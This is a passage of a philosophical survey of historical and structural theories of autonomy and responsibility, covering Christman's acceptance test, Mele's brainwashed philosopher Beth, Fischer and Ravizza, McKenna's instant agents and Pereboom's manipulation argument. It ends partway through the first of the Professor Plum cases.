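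Quante argues that Christman does not make clear how much alienation rules out autonomy. If only deep alienation does, people can be autonomous with respect to values they dislike, as long as the dislike does not stop them from functioning. If any alienation does, the theory is about as demanding as one that requires wholeheartedness. Quante also points out that people exercise autonomy when they criticise their own traits. They do, but this doesn't make the traits their own. Frankfurt's unwilling addict governs himself to some extent when he condemns his craving, but the craving is still alien to him.

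### Can a manipulator produce acceptance?

Christman used a version of this objection against other theories. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, he argues that brainwashers could make even a whole life coherent. He also criticises Robert Young's view that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. He objects that fierce enough conditioning could make someone identify with a desire even after learning its origin.

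Christman himself guards against such cases by requiring that the person's reflection not be distorted. In the later essay, he excludes factors that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation, and an education that severely limits people's opportunities to raise questions. This requirement deals with brainwashers who damage their victims' ability to think.

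A more careful manipulator could give Karl both the longing for a farm and a settled indifference to where his desires come from, while leaving his ability to reflect intact. Karl then learns how he came to want a farm, considers it calmly for weeks, and doesn't mind. His desire passes the test unless the indifference counts as a distorting factor. But if it does, we have disqualified the indifference because of its origin without asking whether Karl accepts that origin, so his own attitude to the process is no longer decisive.

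The problem isn't just that the indifference guarantees the result, since a kind person's character may equally guarantee that they will approve of their aversion to cruelty, however they acquired it. Quante makes a related point about people who reflect and don't feel alienated when they should. Christman can attribute this to disturbing factors, but then the non-alienation condition isn't what settles whether the person is autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories which merely stipulate that certain influences interfere with reasoning don't explain why those influences threaten self-government. Bypassing is one possible explanation, but a theorist who relies on it has found a fault in the process that doesn't depend on whether the person minds.

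Christman has a good reason not to rely entirely on such faults. Whatever process a critic says destroys autonomy, Christman can imagine someone who autonomously wants their choices to be formed that way. For example, a smoker might ask a hypnotist to remove the desire for cigarettes, and it would be odd to say the hypnotist had made the smoker less self-governing. But this argument works only if the smoker's wish for hypnosis is autonomous. Karl never asked for his indifference, so the argument does not support counting his acceptance.

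The objection shows that acceptance is not sufficient, but a person's refusal to accept a process can still be good evidence against an attitude. Few real manipulators can control both what people want and how they would react to finding out. Many rely on secrecy because their victims would object, and Christman's test identifies those cases.

### Before or after the change?

A person may accept a process before it changes them but not afterwards, or the reverse. Christman's 1991 conditions mostly concern the person while the desire is developing, but his remarks on childhood are about an adult looking back. His 2009 conditions concern someone who already has the value.

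Suppose Karl was devoted to city life in January. If someone had told him then that his feed would make him want a farm, he would probably have stopped watching. Christman would reply that Karl must judge the process and not the result. People often don't want to love a particular person until they do, and their autonomy depends on their attitude to how they fell in love. So we should ask whether Karl in January objected to feeds that select what holds his attention, wherever they lead. But his complaint may be that the feed pushed him in one direction, and he can hardly make this complaint without mentioning where he ended up.

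The change has not yet affected the earlier person's judgement, but they may know too little to judge well. Somebody who has never heard string quartets can't say much about learning to love them, and a small child has no settled views to consult. The later person knows what the new attitude is like, but the process may have shaped the standards they use. Requiring acceptance at both times would protect better against manipulation, but it would again disqualify the love of reading that began with hated lessons.

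The 2009 conditions refer to a person's identity over time, so what the person cared about earlier has some influence on the result. A value that appeared overnight and contradicted everything Karl had cared about would be difficult to fit into the story of his life. However, gradual manipulation can pass this test more easily than sudden manipulation. Karl's preference took months to form, so he can fit it into that story by saying he fell in love with the countryside.

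If we accept the results of forced schooling, the case of the subservient wife becomes harder, because she can also say that her upbringing was strict but that she is happy with how she turned out. The best available reply is that the two histories affected the ability to reflect differently. Lessons in reading and argument help children question what they learn, including the lessons themselves, whereas her upbringing discouraged her from questioning anything. On this reply, it matters little whether the child resisted. Many educations fall in between, such as one that teaches children to argue well about everything except their religion.

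### Reflection that never takes place

Christman's test is hypothetical, so people can pass it without ever thinking about their values. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article objects that someone could spend their whole life in "the deepest dogmatic slumber" and still count as fully autonomous. It also argues that the test is in tension with Christman's politics, because he wants people to speak for themselves, but a hypothetical test lets others decide what those people would accept.

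An account that required actual reflection would face the opposite problem, because people rarely examine even the values they hold most dearly. Reflection can also mislead them. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is married but in love with his cousin Sue. When Jude, who had a strict Christian upbringing, reflects on his feelings, he concludes that they are only friendly concern, and this separates him from the feeling that is more truly his own. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* generalises the worry, arguing that minimal standards of self-appraisal face fatal counterexamples while more robust ones exclude too many people.

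Christman accepts that people often misunderstand their own motives, but he replies that his test doesn't require accurate self-knowledge because it asks how things would seem from the person's own point of view. That point of view may be enough to judge the person's reaction, but the person must still be reacting to an adequate account of what happened. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people's own explanations are a poor source for that account. Karl would learn more from a record of what the system showed him than from his memory of the winter.

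Quante proposes that we presume people are autonomous unless there is a specific reason for doubt. On this approach, Ines would not have to prove that she had reflected properly before others respected her plans. Karl's one-sided feed would be a reason to look more closely at his preference. But if he then heard the full story and did not mind, we would still have to decide whether his answer removed the doubt or was another effect of the feed.

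## Is an attitude non-autonomous when it bypassed the person's judgement?

Some historical theorists assess Karl's preference by the process that produced it, whatever he thinks of that process. They ask whether he came to want a farm by using his own judgement, or whether something produced the wish without engaging his judgement.

### Ann and Beth

The best-known case comes from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann and Beth are philosophers, but Ann produces a great deal of work and Beth very little. One night, brainwashers secretly give Beth the same hierarchy of values as Ann and erase any values that would compete with it. Beth wakes up with a passion for philosophy. In Pugh's retelling in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* (2020), she reflects critically on this passion and embraces it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous in devoting herself to philosophy and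 Beth is not.

Weimer (2009) points out in *Beyond History* that the brainwashers could make the new values central to Beth's identity without damaging her ability to examine her values. She would then usually judge the rest of her life by the new values and seldom judge those values themselves. So bypassing someone's judgement is different from impairing it, which the drugs and intimidation that Christman excludes would do.

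An influence can also appeal to emotion without bypassing judgement. Pugh discusses a woman who returns money she has embezzled after her father tells her that he didn't raise her to be a thief. The remark works through shame, but Pugh thinks the shame helps her see strong reasons not to steal, so the remark engages her judgement. By contrast, a doctor who tells a reluctant patient that all the other patients do as they are told gives the patient no reason to accept the treatment, and instead exploits a wish to be a good patient.

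### Being stuck with an attitude

Mele does not disqualify every attitude that bypassed the person's judgement. On his 1995 account, as Weimer sets it out, a person does not have an attitude autonomously if all of the following are true:

- The person acquired the attitude in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their mental life.
- As a result, they are practically unable to shed it.
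- They did not arrange the bypassing themselves.
- They neither have nor had other attitudes that would support identifying with it, not counting attitudes that are themselves unsheddable products of bypassing they didn't ask for.

The relevant capacities include the capacities to assess and revise one's values, and to identify with values after informed, critical reflection. People are practically unable to shed an attitude if their psychology prevents them from creating the conditions in which they could give it up, and those conditions won't arise otherwise.

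Being unable to give up an attitude doesn't by itself make it non-autonomous. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do nothing but stand by his protest, and a devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children. If these attitudes developed through the person's own judgement, Mele's conditions don't count against them. The conditions also don't count against an implanted attitude that the person could get rid of, since keeping it is then partly up to them.

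A person can also get stuck with an attitude that didn't bypass their judgement. Mele describes an addiction specialist, Alice, who carefully decides to become a heroin addict to study the experience. She later judges the experiment too dangerous, but can't get rid of the desire for heroin. Mele says that she no longer has this desire autonomously. Weimer notes that the four conditions can't explain why, because Alice used her judgement to acquire the desire. He would also require that people can now recognise rationally when they should give up an attitude, and can then do so. Alice fails this requirement, however good the history of her desire, because she can't give the desire up. Luther could meet it if he would have listened to proof that a translator had forged the passages he relied on.

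### Why Mele only rules out bad histories

Mele prefers a negative condition to a positive one mainly because a being with no past might conceivably be responsible for its first action, though he doesn't claim that such a being is possible. He also thinks that requiring people to have acted at least once before would tell us very little about responsibility. Finally, he argues that manipulation cases support only the weaker claim that some histories take responsibility away, not the claim that everyone needs a history of some other kind to be responsible.

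In *Manipulated Agents* (2019), Mele uses a new case, quoted in Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*, to defend a negative condition on moral responsibility. As a teenager, Sally realised that she was self-centred and somewhat cruel, and she worked hard to become one of the kindest people on Earth. One night, psychologists erase her values and implant murderous ones. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour George, but she sees no good reason not to and kills him. The psychologists undo the changes when she falls asleep. Sally could meet any structural condition on responsibility when she kills George, but Mele judges that she is not responsible. Cyr reports that most participants in some experiments on similar cases seem to agree.

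The 2019 condition no longer mentions unsheddable values, a term that had caused confusion. It applies to a person who was responsible for long-standing values that excluded even a desire to perform a certain action. Manipulators then suddenly and radically change these values without the person's consent, which makes the action attractive. The person is not responsible for performing it if the new values leave them unable to do otherwise, or able to do otherwise only because of other implanted values that are radically unlike the old ones.

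The new condition is easier to defend than the 1995 account but covers much less. It doesn't apply to Karl, because his preference developed over months and nothing in his earlier values excluded wanting a farm. His preference may still be non-autonomous, since Mele describes only one way of losing responsibility. To assess gradual influence, we need something closer to the 1995 account.

Some philosophers reject Mele's verdicts. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, considers a version in which manipulation turns Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. He argues that she can be blameworthy, because blame depends on the ill will her actions show towards others. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* takes the milder position that such a change might reduce blame but does not remove it.

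Pugh accepts that Beth may not be accountable for what she does, but argues that she is autonomous. Suppose she will be paralysed unless she has an operation that would lower her IQ by about five points. She might have agreed to it before the brainwashing, but now she cares only about philosophy and refuses. Pugh thinks it is clear that she can refuse autonomously.

Her doctors probably should respect her refusal, but the reason might be that she is a competent adult and nobody else has a better claim to decide. That reason would apply even if the values behind the refusal were not her own. An autonomous person can have some attitudes that are not autonomous, so the example does not refute Mele.

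### Taking responsibility for how one acts

Fischer and Ravizza defend a positive condition in *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that people are responsible for an action only if the mechanism behind it (the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation) is their own and is moderately reasons-responsive.

We test whether a mechanism is responsive to reasons by asking how it would work if the person had different reasons. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, explains that the theory demands more of people's ability to recognise reasons than of their ability to act on them. Mele objects that this standard is too lenient. He imagines Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years, although he would leave if the house were on fire. Fred counts as responsive enough under the original theory,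 but Fischer is open to raising the standard.

People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which has three conditions. They must see that their choices have effects in the world. They must accept that they are fair targets for reactions such as gratitude and resentment when they act from this mechanism. And they must base both beliefs appropriately on their evidence. The third condition makes the theory historical if, as Mele suggests, it requires people to have learned partly from the consequences of their past actions.

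The theory is harder to apply to Beth. Her deliberation still responds to reasons, and she had presumably come to see herself as responsible for acting on it long before the brainwashing. If her mechanism is still ordinary deliberation, it is already her own, so she is responsible for acting on the implanted values. Fischer and Ravizza hold that in some manipulation cases the mechanism is not the person's own, but to apply this to Beth, they need to explain why deliberating from implanted values is a different mechanism from deliberating from the old ones. Even then, she might take responsibility for the new mechanism after seeing its effects for a few months, without changing any of her new values.

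Mele challenges the ownership conditions with the case of Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody is ever a fair target for praise or blame. Phil fails the condition that people see themselves as fair targets, although he seems as responsible as anyone else. Fischer replies that he could drop that condition and keep the other two. Mele later extended the case to challenge the condition about evidence. Surgeons secretly give Phil the belief that he is a fair target. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that most readers would deny him credit just because this belief did not come from experience.

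### Hypnosis, familiarity and upbringing

Suppose the smoker who asks a hypnotist for help then finds cigarettes disgusting. The hypnosis bypasses her judgement, and she may be unable to shed the disgust. On Mele's 1995 account, the disgust is still her own because she arranged the bypassing. Gertler argues similarly about beliefs in a chapter for *The Fragmented Mind*. She describes a thinker who struggles to bring a belief into line with her reasons and succeeds only by non-rational methods. Gertler holds that the thinker is responsible for the resulting belief, and that the process expresses her rationality.

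Suppose the hypnotist treated the smoker secretly in her sleep, so the smoker did not arrange the treatment. Mele's conditions still do not disqualify her disgust at smoking, because she already wanted to quit and this wish supports identifying with the disgust. They would disqualify the same disgust in a contented smoker who had no wish to quit. Both verdicts seem right, although the hypnotist has wronged both smokers.

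Fischer and Ravizza's theory traces responsibility in the arranged hypnosis back to the smoker's decision, as with the driver who chose to get drunk. It can't do this for the secret hypnosis. When the disgust makes her refuse a cigarette, she may not yet have taken responsibility for the mechanism that produces her refusal. Mele's theory fits this case better because it takes into account what she already wanted.

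Mere exposure is a much weaker influence. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even if they have learned nothing good about them. Some of Karl's fondness for farms may come from this familiarity. That part bypassed his judgement, but he might lose it after an unpleasant week on a farm. If he can shed it, Mele's conditions don't count against it. This is reasonable, because if bypassing were enough to disqualify an attitude, few people's tastes in food or music would be their own.

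However, people may never question a preference that they could easily give up. Pugh imagines someone who wants to give to charity because of subliminal advertising. If they find out, they can object to the advertising and still decide that giving is worthwhile, and Pugh thinks the desire is then their own. But subtle influences often give people no reason to reconsider in this way. Mele's test depends on whether Karl could shed his fondness, even if nothing will ever prompt him to try.

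On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the answer depends on which mechanism we examine. If Karl deliberates normally about whether to move, his decision can come from a reasons-responsive mechanism of his own, even if familiarity influenced what he likes. But Fischer says the theory also covers character traits and emotions, and Karl became fond of farms through mere exposure, a process that did not respond to reasons at all.

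Values acquired in early childhood are a harder case for Mele. Pugh objects that everyone acquires some values before they can think critically, and that adults can't shed all of these. If such values are still autonomous, Pugh sees no good reason to treat Beth's differently. Mele could reply that a capacity can't be bypassed before it exists. A two-year-old who learns to share has little ability to assess values, whereas Beth was an adult who had that ability when the brainwashers bypassed it.

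This reply makes it harder to object to an upbringing that prevents judgement from developing. Christman's subservient wife may have had little capacity for judgement to bypass when she learned her values, because her upbringing discouraged her from questioning them. Weimer's requirement about the present deals with her case better, because meeting it depends on whether she can now recognise good reasons to give those values up.

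Mele's recent work on children suggests that even modest capacities to control one's values matter. He imagines a kind boy, Mickey, who is almost old enough to be morally responsible. Manipulators give him the values of a little rascal overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. McKenna argues that children's first values are a matter of luck, so it doesn't matter how they got them, although some values may be bad enough to impair moral agency. Mele replies that Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and so had some control over his values, though not enough for moral responsibility. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey, but the 2019 condition can't explain why, because Mickey was not yet responsible for a long-standing set of values.

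Fischer and Ravizza explain more clearly how children can become responsible without having chosen their first values. Through moral education, children gradually learn that their choices affect the world and that other people can fairly react to them. But the subservient wife may have learned the same things about herself from good evidence, so this account does not identify what was wrong with her upbringing.

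### Deceiving someone whose judgement works well

Suppose Karl never used the feed. Instead, a neighbour who wants to sell some land shows him forged accounts in which smallholdings make a good profit. Karl checks the sums, compares the profit with his salary, and comes to want a farm. The neighbour has influenced him through Karl's own judgement. In a causal graph, the influence runs from the material to reflection and then to the preference (M → R → P), the same path honest advice would take.

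So the neighbour has not bypassed Karl's judgement in the ordinary sense. Karl may not be stuck with the preference either, since he might give it up if he saw the real accounts. Mele's conditions therefore don't disqualify the preference, even though lying is an obvious way to take control of someone's decision.

We could try to extend bypassing to cover Karl's case, since Mele's list of capacities includes identifying with values after informed reflection, and the forged accounts prevent Karl from being informed. But a misprint in an honest farming manual could also leave him uninformed. If the misprint also bypasses his judgement, bypassing includes ordinary mistakes. If only the forgery does, the difference lies in the neighbour's intentions, because Karl reasons in the same way in both cases.

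Adding a separate condition about beliefs is more promising. Mele's account allows this, because bypassing is only one way for an attitude to lack autonomy. The condition can't require people to be right about everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories like Mele's allow people to govern themselves while holding all kinds of false beliefs about what they have reason to do.

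Pugh proposes that each autonomous decision requires certain true beliefs. A man does not autonomously choose a vasectomy if he doesn't understand that it will make him infertile. But a patient can autonomously choose an operation while falsely believing that it will succeed. Pugh accepts that it can be rational to believe a liar, but holds that lies undermine autonomy when they deprive people of a true belief that their decision requires.

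Leaving something out can do the same. Pugh describes a patient, Maurice, whose doctor avoids telling him that he has motor neurone disease. The doctor says only that Maurice will become weaker and that the staff will make him comfortable, so Maurice concludes that his condition is not very serious. Pugh counts this as deception even if the doctor did not mean to mislead him.

Karl's original feed also left things out. On Pugh's view, these omissions could make a decision to buy a farm less than autonomous, whether or not anyone intended them. But Pugh also thinks that people have some responsibility to inform themselves, and that patients depend on their doctors for information more than most people depend on others in everyday life. Karl could have looked up how often small farms fail. Pugh's condition also concerns decisions, so it is less clear which facts Karl needs to know for his desire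 for a farm to be autonomous.

Fischer and Ravizza can deal with deception in a similar way. Fischer says their theory concerns the freedom that responsibility requires, not the knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* also treats these as separate questions, at least initially. So Karl could be in control when he buys the land and still have an excuse if the purchase ruins his family, because he relied on forged accounts. We may be able to use this to decide whether to blame him, but not whether his wish for a farm is his own.

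Pugh's condition depends on what people believe now and whether it is true, so it is not historical. The forged accounts and the misprint are therefore equally damaging in this respect. Pugh adds that a deliberate deceiver violates another kind of freedom. A ship's captain may lose control because she is lost or because someone else has seized the helm, but she is subject to another person's will only in the second case. This explains why the forgery seems worse than the misprint, even if Karl ends up with the same beliefs.

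If the neighbour later confesses and shows Karl the real accounts, Karl may reconsider and still want a farm. A historical theorist could object that the wish began with a lie, but would need to explain why this still matters after Karl has weighed the true figures. Or Karl may keep wanting a farm just because he is used to the idea, although he now thinks it would be a mistake. He would then be in much the same position as Alice, and we would have to ask whether he can give the wish up.

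## Can two people with identical minds differ in autonomy?

Ines and Karl remember different winters, so a structural theorist who judges them differently can point to a difference in their minds. Beth is a harder case, because we can suppose that her mind now matches Ann's as closely as we like. Brainwashers gave her Ann's values overnight. Weimer calls such pairs psychological twins and thinks they support the historical approach.

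McKenna points out, however, that as Mele understands the case, neither Ann nor Beth could have done anything except her philosophical work. Ann's freedom then comes from the earlier choices that made her so single-minded. Beth made no such choices, so even a structural theorist can judge the two differently, as with the two drunk drivers. McKenna therefore changes the story so that both women still have values they can't shed, but either could act against them, for instance by going to a beloved sister's wedding instead of working on an article all weekend. He is still drawn to the historical verdict, because Ann came to her values by her own efforts, while the brainwashers forced Beth's values on her.

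### A woman with no past

McKenna argues for the other side using the case of Suzie Instant, whom a god creates in a moment as an apparently normal thirty-year-old. Suzie remembers her father buying her a pony for her twelfth birthday, although this never happened. She believes she worked for years to acquire her values, and is proud of it. She responds to reasons and can resist temptation. When she has to choose between acting on one of her unsheddable values and violating it, she acts on it, though she could have done otherwise. McKenna finds it hard to see why she isn't acting freely, if freedom is compatible with determinism.

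The same god also creates Suzie Normal, but as a fertilised egg, and leaves her to grow up in the usual way. At thirty, she has exactly the same mind as Suzie Instant and makes the same choice. Anyone who thinks freedom is compatible with determinism will find it hard to deny that Suzie Normal chose freely. It then seems arbitrary to deny that Suzie Instant did too, just because the causes of her choice took a moment instead of thirty years.

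McKenna next supposes that Suzie Normal's life has been exactly like Ann's. Suzie Instant then has the same mind as Ann, and so the same mind as Beth. If Suzie Instant's present features are enough to make her free, they are enough to make Beth free too. But if Beth isn't free, those features are not enough, and Suzie Instant isn't free either.

David Zimmerman calls beings like Suzie "instant agents", and they may be impossible. Mele notes that on Donald Davidson's view, a being who sprang into existence fully formed would at first have no thoughts, so it couldn't act. Mele's "minutelings" avoid this problem. Technicians grow cloned human bodies, keep them unconscious for years, and then give each one a copy of a real person's psychology. Each resulting being can live for at most a minute. Its thoughts have a suitable origin, but somebody might argue that it is the original person in a second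 place, and so has a past after all.

Mele takes no position on whether a minuteling is responsible for what it decides. He suggests that such stories are hard to judge because they combine a child's first responsible act, such as helping a playmate find his shoes, with extreme adult behaviour such as murder. He is much more confident about victims of brainwashing. So anyone who shares his reactions and must give up one of the two verdicts has some reason to keep the one about Beth.

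### Is it enough to lack a bad past?

A historical theorist may be able to keep both verdicts. On a negative condition like Mele's, Beth fails because her past includes the brainwashing, and Suzie passes because she has no past. Suzie's freedom depends on both her present features, which Beth shares, and the absence of a bad history. Mele quotes Ishtiyaque Haji's similar view that responsible agents need not have a past, but that if they have one, it must be of a certain sort.

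McKenna doubts that there is a good reason to stop at a negative condition. He imagines another philosopher, Ann*, whose parents were both obsessive professors. She absorbed their values without questioning them, and now she can't shed them. If brainwashers replaced these values, she would lose nothing that she had worked for. The brainwashing would still undermine her freedom, and McKenna thinks the natural explanation is that it would deprive her of the opportunity to form her own values. But if freedom requires having had that opportunity, Suzie Instant isn't free either, because she has only just come into existence.

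Another possible explanation is that the brainwashers would override Ann*'s ability to assess her values, which she had even though she never used it. The god who made Suzie didn't override anyone's abilities, because she didn't exist until he made her. This explains what went wrong in Beth's case without requiring that anyone had a past opportunity, so the negative condition isn't arbitrary.

The negative condition has an odd consequence. Suppose the brainwashers destroy Beth's mind and put a new one in her body. If the result is a new person, she is an instant agent and meets the condition, whereas if enough of Beth is left for her to survive, she fails it. The brainwashers could therefore ensure that whoever wakes up is autonomous by doing more damage. A defender of the condition can accept this, since destroying Beth would wrong her more than changing her values, but whether the person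 who wakes up is autonomous then depends heavily on whether she is still Beth.

### Does Beth govern herself after the brainwashing?

Nomy Arpaly, whose view McKenna reports, agrees that the brainwashers violated Beth's autonomy in one sense, by taking away a character she had formed for herself. But Beth may still be autonomous now. Someone kidnapped and taken to a foreign country may later build a life there freely, however badly the kidnappers behaved. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the kidnapped person chooses the new life by her own standards, whereas the brainwashers also changed Beth's standards.

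McKenna suggests other reasons why we hesitate to hold Beth responsible. Ann may be responsible for more than Beth is, since both are responsible for missing the wedding but only Ann is responsible for becoming someone who would miss it. He also asks readers to imagine in detail that Beth has insulted their child or cheated them out of money, and thinks that resentment may then seem appropriate even if they know her history. Finally, we can have good reasons not to blame people who deserve blame. If the manipulators restore a victim's old values right after she does wrong, there is no point in blaming her. McKenna compares her to a wrongdoer who falls into a coma just as someone starts to blame them. These points help less with autonomy, because whether Beth's love of philosophy is her own doesn't depend on whether anyone should resent her.

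Pugh explains this difference between autonomy and responsibility, on which he relies, using Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability. Conduct is attributable to people when it makes sense to appraise them for it as adopters of ends, and they are accountable for it when they deserve a sanction. Pugh suggests that Beth's conduct is attributable to her even if she is not accountable for it, and that autonomy requires only attributability. Her case might then show that responsibility has historical conditions without showing that autonomy does. But a historical theorist can reply that Beth did not adopt her new ends, because the brainwashers chose them for her. Watson's distinction therefore clarifies Pugh's position but gives a historical theorist little reason to accept that position.

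Pugh takes a distinction between source historicism and process historicism from Zimmerman's *That Was Then, This Is Now* (2003). Source historicists hold that it matters how a person acquired an attitude. Process historicists hold that the states and processes that make people autonomous extend over time. Pugh rejects source historicism but thinks that process historicism matters, because values can represent a person's own point of view partly by being lasting and stable.

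This seems to count against Beth's autonomy on her first morning, when she has had her new values for only a few hours. Pugh calls her autonomous without specifying how long she has had them. His view also seems not to be purely structural, since two people could have identical minds at the same moment even though only one of them has had those values for years.

Pugh also has a practical objection to historical conditions. Some patients behave uncharacteristically after deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses electrodes in the brain. Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman discuss a hypothetical patient who becomes addicted to gambling after the treatment and endorses the new behaviour. They think he is not fully responsible, because the treatment appears to have caused his endorsement as well. Pugh replies, citing Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, that there is very little evidence that the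 stimulation itself causes such changes. It may have unmasked existing psychiatric symptoms, or the patient may be finding it hard to adjust to life after a long illness. So a historical theory may be hardest to apply in the cases where people most want to use it. This is a good reason for doctors not to rely on one, but autonomy could still depend on history, just as whether a painting is a forgery depends on its history even if nobody can trace it.

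### Nobody chooses their first attitudes

Historical theories may seem to imply that no one is autonomous. Suppose an attitude is a person's own only if they formed it on the basis of attitudes that were already their own. Those earlier attitudes must meet the same condition, and so on back to infancy, when there were no earlier attitudes to rely on. The first attitudes were therefore not the person's own, and neither was anything that developed from them. McKenna mentions a related worry, which he finds in Richard Double and Watson, that asking about the origins of agency helps those who think determinism rules out freedom.

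In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), Robert Noggle addresses the problem by giving up the demand that people have created themselves from the beginning. Pugh quotes his claim that there is "no self before the socialization that creates it". This supports the reply that nobody can bypass a toddler's judgement before she has any.

Mele rejects a similar regress about responsibility, for much the same reason that Cyr gave in Frankfurt's defence: a child's first responsible action must come from a state of mind for which the child was not responsible. But Mele thinks the child might still be less than fully responsible for that action. A parallel view of autonomy would allow children's attitudes to become their own by degrees.

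Haji and Stefaan Cuypers explain in more detail how an upbringing can give children attitudes without making those attitudes inauthentic. They distinguish an early stage of agency from a later one, at which the person can act freely and responsibly. Whether an attitude that parents instil at the early stage is authentic depends on whether instilling it in that way would prevent the child from later becoming responsible for what she does because of it. Teaching a child to keep promises normally passes this test, but frightening her so badly that she can never question an order does not.

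Haji and Cuypers can apply this to Christman's subservient wife, whose upbringing discouraged her from questioning her values. But she may be responsible for much of what she does, so to judge her autonomy we would need to ask whether her upbringing prevented her from governing herself. The answer depends on what she can do now, so it is hard to see how this test could distinguish two women who had very different childhoods but now have exactly the same abilities. A historical theorist can therefore nearly agree with a structural theorist about early childhood and still disagree about what happens to adults.

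The regress is more of a problem for positive conditions. McKenna's suggestion that people must have had an opportunity to form their own values doesn't require them to have created themselves, but he admits it is unclear how many people have had this opportunity. Manuel Vargas argues that people's best efforts to form their characters can have results nobody could reasonably have expected. For example, a shy student might join a debating society to gain confidence and gradually come to despise anyone who argues badly. Vargas's general view is that history sometimes matters to responsibility, but less often than we might think.

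Structural theorists also have to deal with luck, since their theories allow people to be responsible because of characters they merely happened to have. In *Moral Responsibility, Luck, and Compatibilism*, Cyr proposes a solution to the problem of luck in one's constitution and finds a reason to prefer a historical theory. McKenna, who was undecided in 2012, later proposed a historical theory in *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility*.

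### How long before an attitude becomes one's own?

Ten years after the brainwashing, Beth may have written books, taught students and lost friends, and still love philosophy. It would be strange to keep treating that love as the brainwashers' work. Frankfurt can say it was hers as soon as the brainwashing ended. Historical theorists have to explain how brainwashing that once made her love of philosophy non-autonomous could stop doing so. Mele's 2019 condition covers only "very recent" manipulation, so it would not excuse what Beth does ten years later, but he does not specify when manipulation stops being recent.

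Time alone can't restore autonomy. If Beth had spent the ten years in a coma, she would have no better claim to her values when she woke up, so what she does with them must matter. Pugh says both he and Mele can allow that people make a desire their own by deciding to keep it once they know its dubious history. If the manipulators had implanted only one desire, Beth might do this in an evening by judging it against the rest of her values. But they also gave her the values she would use to judge it, and on Mele's account an endorsement that comes from those values doesn't count if she can't give them up.

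Over the years, she will form other attitudes. She might become fond of a student who is bad at philosophy, or take time off to look after her mother and miss her work less than she expected. Such experiences give her standards that did not come from the brainwashers, although her implanted values will have affected whom she met and what she noticed. If she then asks whether philosophy deserves so much of her life and decides that it does, her devotion has a new cause. A historical theorist can say that this later history is now the relevant one for judging her autonomy.

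Weimer requires that a person both develop an attitude autonomously and maintain it autonomously. So if someone didn't develop an attitude autonomously, maintaining it carefully isn't enough unless that amounts to developing it again. Weimer also discusses Richard Arneson's proposal that people who have chosen a plan of life after critical reflection need only remain disposed to review it if unexpected evidence calls for that, even if they never do. This seems enough for Ann but not for Beth, who could have had the same disposition on her first morning. As long as she doesn't use it, she still has her values only because of the brainwashers.

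Whether Beth can give up the values also depends on the period we consider. McKenna notes that people who can't shed a value now may eventually be able to, through therapy or education. Beth might be stuck with her devotion to philosophy this week but not over the next five years. Mele defines being unable to shed a value relative to a period, so his 1995 conditions could disqualify her devotion at first but not later, even though the way she acquired it hasn't changed. This doesn't imply a fixed number of years. Someone who faces hard choices and meets people who disagree with her may recover sooner than someone whose new values are never tested.

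A structural theorist could reply that these experiences leave traces in Beth's mind, so her present psychology explains why her values are now her own. But brainwashers could give another woman a mind identical to Beth's, including false memories of the same ten years. If that woman's values are not yet her own when she wakes up, then Beth's recovery depended on what she did during those years, not only on what she now remembers and wants.

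Gradual manipulation is harder to assess than sudden manipulation. Suppose the brainwashers had replaced one hundredth of Beth's values each night for a hundred nights. She would never wake up astonished at herself, and each new value might fit well with most of those she had the day before. Pugh emphasises stability and coherence, so he might object less to this than to an overnight change. Mele's 1995 conditions are stricter. By the fiftieth night, half of Beth's values are implanted, and if she can't shed them, they don't count as support for the next change.

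The slow method may be worse for Beth in one respect, since she never notices a contrast that would make her ask what had happened. But it also gives her a hundred days to try out the new values, and she might reject some or find her own reasons to keep others. Karl had months to do the same while he watched his videos. He could have visited a farm or talked to Ines's cousin, but his feed rarely gave him a reason to. Working on a smallholding through a wet February would probably do more to make the wish his own than wanting one for another ten years.

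## What do manipulation arguments about free will show about history?

Historical theorists use Beth's case to argue that brainwashing takes away something that an ordinary life does not. Other philosophers use very similar cases to argue that, if determinism is true, people with ordinary lives are no better off than Beth. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists hold that people could be free and morally responsible in such a world, and incompatibilists deny it.

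A manipulation argument is an argument for incompatibilism. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give its usual form:

- A manipulated person is neither free nor responsible for a certain action (the no-freedom premise).
- Nothing that matters to freedom or responsibility distinguishes this person from ordinary people in a deterministic world (the no-difference premise).
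- So ordinary people in a deterministic world are neither free nor responsible for what they do.

Compatibilists have to reject one of the premises. Frankfurt rejects the no-freedom premise, because he thinks it doesn't matter how people came to be as they are. Compatibilists who hold a historical theory usually reject the no-difference premise. They think the manipulated person's past contains something that ordinary pasts don't, so they need to say what it is.

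The argument concerns responsibility in a demanding sense, which Derk Pereboom calls basic desert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that people who are responsible in this sense and knowingly do wrong deserve blame just because they did it, whether or not blaming them does any good.

### Professor Plum

Pereboom's four-case argument is the most widely discussed manipulation argument. In each case, Professor Plum murders Ms White because he stands to gain from it. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, quotes the original versions from 2001, which differ in what made Plum selfish:

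1. Neuroscientists created Plum and can control him with a radio-like device. They produce his selfish reasoning directly, from moment to moment.
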